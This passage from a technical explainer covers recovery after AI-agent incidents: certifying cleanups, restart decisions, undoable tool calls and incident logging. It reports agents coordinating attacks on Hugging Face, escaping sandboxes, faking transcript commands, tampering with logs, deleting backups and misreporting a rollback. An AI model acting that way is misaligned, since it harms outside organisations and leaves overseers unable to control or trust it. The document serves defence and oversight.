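Elapsed time can also overstate how well containment worked, so it is more useful to count comparable runs. Agents got back online after 46 hours and 50 minutes, but cyber evaluations, the kind of run that had caused the trouble, had resumed only on 7 July and were running for at most about a day of that period.

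Suppose an operator runs 60 agents after a cleanup, checks each run carefully, and finds no recurrence. If the chance of a recurrence in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that all 60 are clean is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If the true failure rate were higher than about 5%, 60 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. The rate could be zero, but it could also be 3% or 4%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

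| Clean, independent runs | 95% upper bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A 5% bound gives little reassurance at the scale of OpenAI's evaluations. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. At a 5% rate, 20,000 runs would produce 1,000 recurrences, and even at 0.1% they would produce 20. A single recurrence may matter, since one agent started the message board that about 1,200 eventually used. If only one agent in 10,000 would start such a board, 60 test runs would have a 99.4% chance of missing the problem.

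The test runs also have to resemble the ones that went wrong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. If the operator chose 60 tasks at random, only about 13 would come from this group, which is the most likely to cause trouble. Thirteen clean runs would give an upper bound of about 21% on how often the problem recurs in these tasks. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had a larger reasoning budget, so test runs with a small budget would underestimate the risk.

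Evidence from one deployment also may not apply to another if their safeguards differ. On 20 July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring limited access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. That was useful evidence about that deployment but weak evidence about the ExploitGym runs, in which those safeguards were deliberately switched off, as OpenAI explained the next day.

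The calculation also assumes that each run is independent, and the July runs clearly weren't. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. When agents share a server, one agent's discovery can change what all of them do, and if no agent makes it, they may all look safe.

Suppose the 60 runs consist of six groups of ten, each sharing a server, and the agents in a group always behave alike. The operator then has only six independent results. The upper bound rises from about 5% to 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), and it now applies to the chance that a whole group goes wrong. Real groups will usually fall between complete independence and identical behaviour, but it's hard to know where before an incident.

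Running each agent on its own copy of the server would make the results more independent but prevent the agents from communicating, which was central to the original problem. If the agents will share services in normal use, the operator should test several whole groups, count each group as one result, and restore the servers between tests so that notes from one group don't affect the next. The groups may still use the same model, prompt and configuration, so a mistake common to all of them won't show up as variation between groups.

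### Who should sign off

The people running an evaluation usually want to restart it, so they shouldn't decide alone whether the cleanup is finished. Security staff are better able to check the servers and credentials, but they may not understand how agents behave. Axios reports that the warning signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on included the message board seen in late May and the port-scanning alert of 27 June.

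A sensible arrangement would be for security staff to certify the technical tests and for researchers who have studied the agents' behaviour to check that the tests cover that behaviour. Someone outside the evaluation team would then make the final decision, with a written list of anything unconfirmed. OpenAI says it is introducing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not say who those people are in its August announcement.

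Approval rules also depend on how carefully people apply them. In April 2026, before its summer incidents, Anthropic stopped changing its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and ways to cheat, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. But it found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

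Outside reviewers can help if their task includes checking the cleanup. Advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, and OpenAI says its board-level Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, independently examined the agents' behaviour, but METR states that OpenAI's investigation process and planned remediation were outside its scope. METR's report, though good evidence of what the agents did, is therefore very little evidence that OpenAI removed everything they left.

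Staff shouldn't automatically be allowed to delete the evidence once a cleanup is signed off. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. The operator may have to keep its frozen storage and transcripts long after the affected systems are back in use.

### When work can resume

OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day after its first rebuild. The restart gave agents the same kind of difficult task on a server they could still misuse, and nobody has published evidence that OpenAI first tested whether the agents could communicate or reach the internet. Restarting then might have been reasonable if the only problem had been a stolen administrator credential.

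After the second cleanup, OpenAI was much more cautious. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then considered each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving its forthcoming Astra model.

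Internal ExploitGym runs stayed disabled, and lower-risk cyber evaluations did not automatically get permission to restart. Anthropic also resumed in stages after its own incidents. By the end of August, its cyber evaluations were running again with new safeguards, and so was most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until people could review them.

Waiting has drawbacks, including for safety. Developers use cyber evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and a long pause can delay that work or encourage them to release a model with less testing. OpenAI partly addressed this by moving safety and alignment work to its new environments first. Restarting workloads one at a time also lets simple tasks resume before dangerous ones are approved.

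Close monitoring after a restart can make it safer to resume work sooner, because it limits how long a missed problem can continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. In its account of the incident, OpenAI also says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

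Even this more careful restart did not prevent another escape. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The configuration error was a new opening, so removing every artifact in the July cleanup would not have been enough to make the environment safe, and the escape doesn't show that the cleanup missed one.

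Before resuming in October, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. It is better to find these weaknesses in a supervised test than in an ordinary run, but each one also shows how quickly an earlier approval can become outdated. Operators should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the network, add a shared service or introduce a more capable model.

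## Building agents whose actions can be undone

Cleanup is much easier if someone saved the prior state before the agent changed it, or held emails until the rest of the task had succeeded. Both are convenient to do with agents that use language models, because the program that carries out each tool call can first save the old value, refuse the call, or hold it for later.

### Earlier research on reversibility

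Researchers studied this problem in reinforcement learning before language models could use tools. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017) trained an agent to do a task and a reset policy to return it to its starting state. If the reset policy seemed unlikely to succeed after the next action, the agent reset instead of taking that action.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduced an agent's reward when it made other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty is:

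*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the state if the agent had done nothing, and the sum covers every state *x* in *S*, the set of possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose there are ten states, all fully reachable if the agent does nothing. If the agent permanently deletes a file and this makes four states unreachable, the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. If it moves the file to a recycle bin instead, the penalty is close to zero.

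Nobody can list every state of a real company's computers, so a practical system has to estimate reversibility. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) trains a neural network to guess which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If the network can't tell, the change can probably be undone. This method needs no human labels, but it can't account for effects the agent never observes, such as someone reading a message.

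These agents learned largely by trial and error, which is risky with actions such as bank payments that may not be refundable. Language-model agents usually act through named tools with written descriptions, so people can label many actions in advance as reversible or irreversible.

### Classifying tool calls

The simplest labels are reversible, compensable and irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

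| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading from a database | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Saving a commit in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Sending content to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

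An action is restorable only if the system has recorded the full prior state, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or used the changed version. A detailed log meets only the first condition.

The same tool can belong in different classes depending on its inputs, so the scheme includes rules for particular cases. Any call the scheme does not cover counts as irreversible. A default like this might have stopped the false police tip, since Claude's instructions did not mention forms, but only if the program could detect that a click was about to submit a form.

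Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible and 49 as restorable or compensable. An agent limited to actions it could easily reverse would lose about three quarters of the 203. The labels are drafts, and they don't measure how often agents use each tool.

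The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI model, agreed with the draft label on only 75, and usually preferred a more severe class for the rest. Some of the differences came from unclear definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosing information. In other cases, the right label depends on the situation. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and restored it, a plain text box came back intact in Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari. A rich-text editor came back empty in all three.

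The protocol has labels such as "read-only" and "destructive", but no way to mark an action as compensable. For 118 of 481 tools, these labels led to a different class from the draft's. An operator relying on the labels would skip approval for 20 tools that require it under the draft.

Better labels may not mean fewer interruptions. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, the scheme would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule that requires approval before any change would have done so 1,895 times. In attacks, the scheme stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where the researchers could identify it, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It stopped the 11 extra actions because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

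*POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a graded reversibility score. It searches a structured description of the tools for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one, and blocks the call if the score is too low. The score shows how hard the action would be to reverse before the agent takes it, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the description.

### Saving an undo with each action

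Once the program has a way to reverse a call, it can save the information needed to do so. Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *GoEX* (2024), early in the development of language-model agents. They argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent should act first and let the user undo the result.

GoEX could, for example, save a local copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, it limits the possible damage through permissions, such as letting the agent read email but not send it. Saving every version takes a lot of storage, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving the state at set points. They also give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but a colleague may already have read the message.

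*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the database idea of a saga to several agents working together. It writes the compensating actions while planning the task and runs them in reverse order if a step fails, as *POLAR* explains. A language model helps write these actions, so they can contain the same kinds of mistakes as the original plan. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that SagaLLM relaxes two database guarantees, atomicity and isolation. As with any saga, other people may therefore see a half-finished task.

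STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, is stricter and allows only actions it can undo (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *STRATUS*). If the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. This soft deletion removes the file from its usual place but lets someone restore it later.

STRATUS keeps a stack of the prior states of everything it changes. After up to 20 commands, it checks a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, it restores all the saved states, starting with the newest.

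Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 |

Failed repairs often left the service in a worse state, so later attempts without undo rarely worked. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight of the 18 it benefited from an artificial fault that, unlike many real faults, disappeared when it restarted the affected component.

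Undo might also encourage an agent to take more risks. STRATUS retried at least once in over 80% of problems and at least five times in over 30%, but the surrounding program retries by design, so these figures aren't evidence that the model chose more dangerous actions because it knew about the undo. Still, every failed attempt can do temporary harm. In one example, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call the higher scores hidden because other agents don't see them, but customers of a live service would notice the harm. Operators should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as require an undo for each.

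A Git branch is a separate line of development where an agent can change code without affecting the main version until someone merges it. A branch can still have effects outside the repository. The one that OpenAI's agents created at Hugging Face triggered a test run that contacted an outside address.

None of this helps if the agent can delete the saved copies, as an agent did at PocketOS. Backups and undo records should be kept in a separate account, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to delete them or shorten the time they are kept. A waiting period before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, provided that the agent can't skip it. Someone should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

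### Holding back what cannot be undone

When an action can't be undone, the best option is often to delay it until the rest of the task has succeeded. Recent systems do this by treating part of an agent's work as a transaction. As *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines it, the transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions, and otherwise the system reverses its effects or compensates for them.

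*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions, such as booking a refundable flight, immediately. When the agent asks to send an email, Atomix queues it and tells the agent so. If the task succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If not, it discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

The researchers ran 500 trials in which the task failed or the system cancelled it, so the email should not have gone out:

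| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 of 500 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 of 500 |

Every method correctly sent all the emails in a separate set of 500 successful tasks. Two other methods that hold emails also made no mistakes, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the protection depends on accurate labels.

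In another test, Atomix had to complete 30 simulated customer-service tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. It finished 17 without leaving unwanted effects. Returning to a checkpoint did almost as well, with 16, while most other methods finished at most two. The main advantage of holding actions is therefore that it prevents irreversible mistakes.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that also holds local changes. The agent edits a temporary copy of its files, and messages to outsiders wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the whole task before applying anything, which can reveal problems that no single step shows. For instance, an agent might read a log containing a secret key, summarise it, and put the summary in a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but together they could leak the key.

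Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows, while methods based on existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon was meant to catch, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. In five scripted failures, it typically restored the local files in about four milliseconds. It can't take back a message after releasing it. It either blocks tools whose effects it can't describe or records them as violations.

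An agent may also act on a mistaken belief. *MemTX* (2026) blocks irreversible calls while the belief behind them is still provisional. A refund, for example, has to wait until the agent has committed its conclusion that the customer is eligible, though that conclusion may still be wrong.

Waiting creates a problem because conditions can change before the agent acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing to put a validated dataset into use. If the dataset then fails another check, the agent should stop, but if someone has only updated an audit record, it can safely continue. A rule that stops the agent after any change would stop it in both cases, so the system should check whether the data is still valid just before using it.

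Holding actions back also can't guarantee that several irreversible ones succeed together. If a task ends with an email and a bank transfer, the email might go out before the transfer fails. Mohammadi and colleagues say that a program above the tools can't prevent this unless the outside services support a shared commit. Atomix can only report which action succeeded.

### A five-step example

Suppose an agent has to move a workshop for 40 people from 12 March to 19 March. It changes the calendar, emails the attendees, books a new room with a $30 cancellation fee, and tries to book the trainer. The trainer is busy, so the fourth step fails, and the agent has not yet cancelled the old room.

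| Step | Class | What happens after the failure | If the system had held the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the calendar | Restorable | Restore 12 March | The same |
| 2. Email the attendees | Irreversible | Send a correction to 40 people | Discard the email |
| 3. Book the new room | Compensable | Cancel it and pay $30 | The same |
| 4. Book the trainer | Compensable | Confirm that no booking exists | The same |
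| 5. Cancel the old room | Hard to recover | Nothing, because it never ran | The same |

Sagas normally compensate in reverse order, but here it would be better to restore the calendar before sending the correction. Otherwise, attendees who check the calendar will still see the wrong date.

Holding the email avoids the correction but not the $30 fee. Reordering the steps can avoid both:

1. Book the trainer.
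2. Book the new room.
3. Change the calendar.
4. Email the attendees.
5. Cancel the old room.

If the trainer is busy, the task now stops with nothing to undo. The agent sends the email before cancelling the old room so that, if the email fails, the workshop can still go ahead on the original date. If the cancellation fails, the company only pays for a room it doesn't need.

The best order for an agent's steps depends on cancellation fees as well as on how likely each step is to fail. Suppose the trainer has a 20% chance of being busy and charges $100 for cancellation, while the new room has a 10% chance of being unavailable and charges $30. If the agent books the trainer first, the expected cancellation cost is 0.8 × 0.1 × $100 = $8. If it books the room first, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.2 × $30 = $5.40, so it should book the room first. If the trainer charged nothing for cancellation,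 the agent should book the trainer first, because the expected cost would be zero.

Sometimes a later step depends on the irreversible one. If the agent needs to know how many people can come before choosing a room, it can't wait until the end to email them. It could instead ask whether they would be free on 19 March. That message remains accurate even if the workshop doesn't move.

### When an undo does harm

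An undo that worked in testing can cause damage if someone else has used the system since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tried a common way of undoing an agent's Git commit, moving the branch back one commit. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

Similarly, when the undo deleted a database table that the agent had created, it also deleted a row that someone else had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed despite the lost row.

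The researchers also tried three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the old file erased later work in all eight cases where there was any. Restoring the old file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit was safe, but it left the agent's edit in place in those eight cases. A merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in the four cases where the two were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped so a person could decide. The researchers made these edits one at a time, so they did not test what happens if someone edits the file during the undo.

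A compensating action can also fail halfway, for instance if a hotel's website is down when the agent tries to cancel a room. Atomix marks such cases as unresolved and reports them to the operator, which is better than retrying indefinitely or reporting that the rollback succeeded.

### Whether agents can undo their own work

So far, ordinary software has done most of the undoing. The undo component in STRATUS simply works through the saved stack, though the paper calls it an agent. Language models are much less reliable when asked to work out how to reverse their own mistakes.

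Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents that control a computer with a mouse and keyboard could return it to an earlier state after an error. They replayed part of a run in which an agent had completed its task, then made it go wrong. After the agent tried to restore the earlier state, they replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeded. This could catch changes that a screenshot would not show, such as an altered settings file.

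Without specific instructions to recover, the best open-weight model, EvoCUA-32B, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had limited success. Telling the models to return to a particular state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so they had some ability they weren't using. But even the best models often failed, and some then continued as if they had succeeded. One agent scrolled to find a font in a menu that was no longer open.

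Adding a recovery step changed the overall success rate only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the changes are similar in size to the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. Stronger models released since then may recover more reliably.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a related ability, which is finishing a task safely after a fault. In the main test, a service made the requested change but its reply never reached the agent. An agent that sees only an error may repeat the request and, for example, charge a customer twice. Two small Llama models completed 84% of tasks without the fault and 47% of those same tasks with it. When the system simply retried after an error, it duplicated an effect in 53% of trials.

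More capable models did not solve this. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of tasks normally, but with simple retries they recovered in only about 21% of the tasks they could otherwise do. The timing of the fault also mattered. These are their results on four of the workflows:

| When the fault happened | Simple retry | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
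| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

When a fault interrupted a change partway through, the agent succeeded only in one workflow, where it could see which part was finished. In another, a leftover lock file stopped Git from continuing. The agent therefore needs a way to see and repair a half-finished change. Sah and colleagues did not test faults during a compensating action, which could be even harder to recover from.

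The most effective remedy was for services to ignore repeated requests. The researchers gave each request an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise repeats. When every service supported these keys, the two commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and caused no duplicates. A private record of the agent's requests barely helped, because it couldn't show whether the service had acted on them.

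One sensible design lets the agent report when something has gone wrong and has ordinary software restore the earlier state. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback but has to give a reason. It then returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores the agent's context and environment while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. This design depends on the agent noticing the problem, and restoring the environment doesn't take back anything the agent has already sent elsewhere. The agent may also misjudge what can be recovered, as when Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

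### Actions outside the tool layer

These systems all require the agent's actions to pass through a program that can record, hold or reverse them. Mohammadi and colleagues state that Atomix doesn't cover calls that bypass it. An agent that has left its sandbox may make many such calls. OpenAI's agents ran much of their attack from a rented sandbox on Modal and left a script running on Hugging Face's servers. An undo system around the original agents would have recorded, at most, the commands that started this activity.

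A general command line makes actions harder to undo even inside the sandbox, since one call can do almost anything. Cordon runs each command on a copy of the files, blocks the network by default, and checks which files changed. That should work well for ordinary mistakes, but Cordon is another sandbox, and its undo system doesn't cover what an agent does after escaping it.

The records of an agent's actions may be false too. Some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. An undo system that relied on that transcript could have saved a way to reverse the command shown but not the one that ran. It is safer to save the prior state from outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't edit it.

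The services an agent affects can also help undo its actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes rollback infrastructure, meaning both the mechanisms for undoing an agent's actions and a way for people or organisations to request a reversal. For example, a bank might reverse incorrect payments made by a malfunctioning agent. It could do this even if the agent had bypassed its operator's tools, because the bank keeps its own records.

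Agents whose actions can be undone seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Most of the difficulty is in undoing effects on outside services, and fewer systems can do this than can correct an agent's memory or reverse an unfinished task.

Shared rollback would also let an operator ask a service to reverse a change instead of needing permission to log in and do it. The service would have to check each request carefully. Otherwise, a fraudster could pay for something, receive it, and then claim an agent had paid by mistake.

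## The logs that cleanup needs

Before anyone can reverse an effect of an agent's actions, such as a payment, they have to identify it, and that depends on what was recorded at the time. Many organisations set up their security logs to detect attacks, so a log may show that an account changed a price without showing the old price, which the person repairing the damage needs.

### Fields for each task

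Working backwards from the cleanup tasks gives a list of fields.

| Task | What responders need to know | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Which related runs are still active | Run, parent run, model version, machine |
| Establish what it did | What it asked for and whether that worked | Exact request, destination, result, time |
| Revoke credentials | Which secrets it used, read or created | An identifier for each credential, its issuer and its expiry |
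| Find planted artifacts | Where each new object is | Identifier and location of every object created |
| Reverse changes | What was there before | Prior state, or a pointer to a saved copy |
| Notify others | Whose systems and data it touched | Owner of the destination, type and quantity of data |
| Check the result | What the system should look like now | All of the above, and the time of each repair |

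Besides recording the credential used for each action, the logging program should scan each reply the agent receives and note any secrets in it, because an agent can read a secret and pass it on without ever using it. The result field needs at least three values: succeeded, refused and unknown. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, so without recorded results, responders would have looked for thousands of effects that did not exist.

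It is easy to log an agent's changes without recording the prior state. After the intrusion, Forrester, a research firm, advised security teams to record the model, prompt, goal, tools, credentials, intermediate decisions, network paths and external effects. Those fields would help establish what an agent did, but none of them holds the earlier value of something it changed. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the agent in Anthropic's January incident gained administrator access and altered account settings. If a log recorded only that the settings had changed, the owner would know where to look but not what to restore.

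No single system can supply every field. The transcript identifies the run and contains the request. A gateway, a program that passes the agent's requests to outside services, can add the credential and the prior state. The service has the identifiers of the objects it created. Network logs can show a connection that bypassed the gateway, though usually not the contents of encrypted traffic. The gateway should give each request its own number, and the service should store that number too, so that these records can be joined reliably.

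### An example record

Suppose the owner of the online shop has authorised an agent to manage stock, and the agent cuts a price it should have left alone. The gateway's record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 |
| Run | Run 33, started by run 2 |
| Agent | Stock assistant, version 12 |
| Credential | Key ending in 7f2a, issued by the shop, can edit products, no expiry |
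| Destination and owner | Product service, owned by the shop |
| Request | Number 9917: set the price of item 1182 to 80 |
| Prior state | Price 100, version 5511 |
| Time before sending | 14 July, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Result | Succeeded |
| Object created | Price version 5512 |
| Secrets in the reply | None |
| Time of reply | 14 July, 02:14:08 UTC |
| Fingerprint of the previous record | e41c… |

With this record, responders can do the following:

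1. Stop run 33, then look for other runs that run 2 started.
2. Ask the shop to revoke the key, and list every other record that mentions it.
3. Check whether version 5512 is still the current price. If it is, restore 100. If somebody has changed it since, ask them first.
4. Find orders for item 1182 placed after 02:14:07 and calculate any undercharge.
5. Send the shop a notice containing the time, the key and both prices.
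6. Confirm that the price is right and that the key no longer works.

The record can't show where the new price went next. If the shop automatically sent it to a comparison website, the shop needs its own record of that message.

### Recording an action before it happens

The gateway should write every field up to and including "time before sending" before it sends the request, and add the rest when the reply arrives. If it wrote the whole record afterwards, a crash between sending the request and writing the record could leave a changed price with no record of the change. Databases guard against crashes in the same way, using write-ahead logging.

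If a record has no second half, the outcome is unknown. Responders can then use the request number to find out from the service what happened to, for example, request 9917.

A clerk might also enter a different price in the short time between the gateway reading the old price and changing it. The gateway can guard against this by asking the service to make the change only if version 5511 is still current. Many services don't support such conditions, and for those the recorded prior state may occasionally be wrong.

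If the log stops working, the gateway has to either refuse requests or let them through unrecorded. Refusing requests that change data but allowing reads seems a reasonable compromise, though a log failure then causes an outage for whoever depends on the agent.

### Detecting altered records

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, so the log should be stored somewhere the agent can't write. The gateway's account should be able to add records but not edit or delete them. Administrators should keep the logging system's credentials out of any store the agent might reach, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors.

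In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Logging Reference Architecture, a guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guide calls logging infrastructure "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection". It also warns organisations not to keep the only lasting record of an event in their analysis software, because the software may have discarded details when importing it.

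A hash chain makes later alterations visible. A hash function turns a record into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint in the chain depends on the one before. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to produce two different records with the same fingerprint. A toy version shows the idea. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new record, and keep the last three digits. For three successive prices, starting from 0:

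1. Price 100: 0 × 7 + 100 = 100
2. Price 80: 100 × 7 + 80 = 780
3. Price 90: 780 × 7 + 90 = 5550, which becomes 550

Suppose an intruder changes the second price to 85. Its fingerprint should now be 785, and the third should be 585, the last three digits of 785 × 7 + 90 = 5585. The log still has 780 and 550, so anyone who recalculates the chain will see that something has changed.

An intruder with full control of the log could replace those fingerprints too. To make this detectable, the logging system should regularly send the latest fingerprint and the number of records to a separate system. If that system holds the fingerprint 550, a rewritten chain ending in 585 won't match. Comparing the record counts also shows whether somebody has removed records from the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

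An intruder can still rewrite records newer than the last copy. If the system sends a copy every five minutes, an intruder working at the pace of OpenAI's agents on 11 July could rewrite the records of about 27 actions. A hash chain also can't detect a record that was false when the gateway wrote it.

### Keeping usable secrets out

A log of exact requests can easily end up storing working passwords. To avoid this, the gateway can hold the credentials and add them after each request leaves the sandbox, so that they never reach the agent or its transcript. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to handle its API keys in a similar way.

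This doesn't deal with secrets that the agent finds for itself. The logging program can replace each of those with a fingerprint, so that responders who learn of a stolen token can calculate its fingerprint and search for every run in which it appeared. An ordinary hash is too weak a fingerprint for short passwords, since a computer can hash all 100 million eight-digit codes in seconds and look for a match. The program should therefore use a keyed hash, which requires a secret key, and the operator should keep that key away from the log.

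Responders sometimes need the original secret, for example when the issuer can't find the account without it. The operator could keep an encrypted copy for a short time and require two people to approve decrypting it.

### Gaps between vendors and subagents

An agent may start subagents, some of which may run on another company's machines, so each record needs the parent run's number, and each vendor has to pass that number on. All four of Anthropic's intrusions took place in evaluations that one partner, Irregular, had built. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Until the summer, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

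Run numbers alone aren't enough either. In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same company in four separate runs. Someone who traced only one run and its subagents would have missed the other three, but a search for the company's address would have found them all.

A shared credential, like the one for OpenAI's package server, groups together activity that responders need to separate. An operator that gives each run its own short-lived credential can identify the run from the service's log, even if the transcript is missing.

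Logging can also fail silently. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use turned off the filters that block dangerous requests for outside contractors. It also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so finding those requests later meant going back to the raw transcripts. The setting that turns off a safeguard should never also turn off the log that would show this had happened.

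Two measures make gaps easier to notice. If records have consecutive numbers, a jump from 48213 to 48220 shows that six are missing. If the logging program writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, responders can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

### How long to keep logs

An operator needs its logs for at least as long as it takes to discover an incident. The 2026 cases varied a great deal.

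| Case | When it happened | When the operator discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's production systems | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three intrusions | April | 24 July | 85–114 days |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | January | August | 182–242 days |

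Anthropic gives only the months for the January case, but even the shortest possible delay, from 31 January to 1 August, is more than six months. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would have had nothing left to search. Anthropic could still search because it had kept the transcripts.

The owner of the affected system needs logs for longer than the operator does. Anthropic had notified everyone involved by 9 September. If the January victim was notified that day and kept logs for six months, its oldest records would have been from 9 March, and those from January would have been gone. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends keeping AI service logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, with longer-term storage for investigations. An owner without the longer-term storage would also have lost the January records.

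Past incidents are a poor guide to how long logs should be kept. An operator that keeps logs for six months will rarely discover an older incident, so six months will seem like enough. The January case is known only because the records survived.

Keeping all logs for twelve months would have covered every case in the table and left at least four months for the investigation. Stopping automatic deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident also helps, because otherwise the oldest evidence would keep disappearing during the investigation.

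### What storage costs

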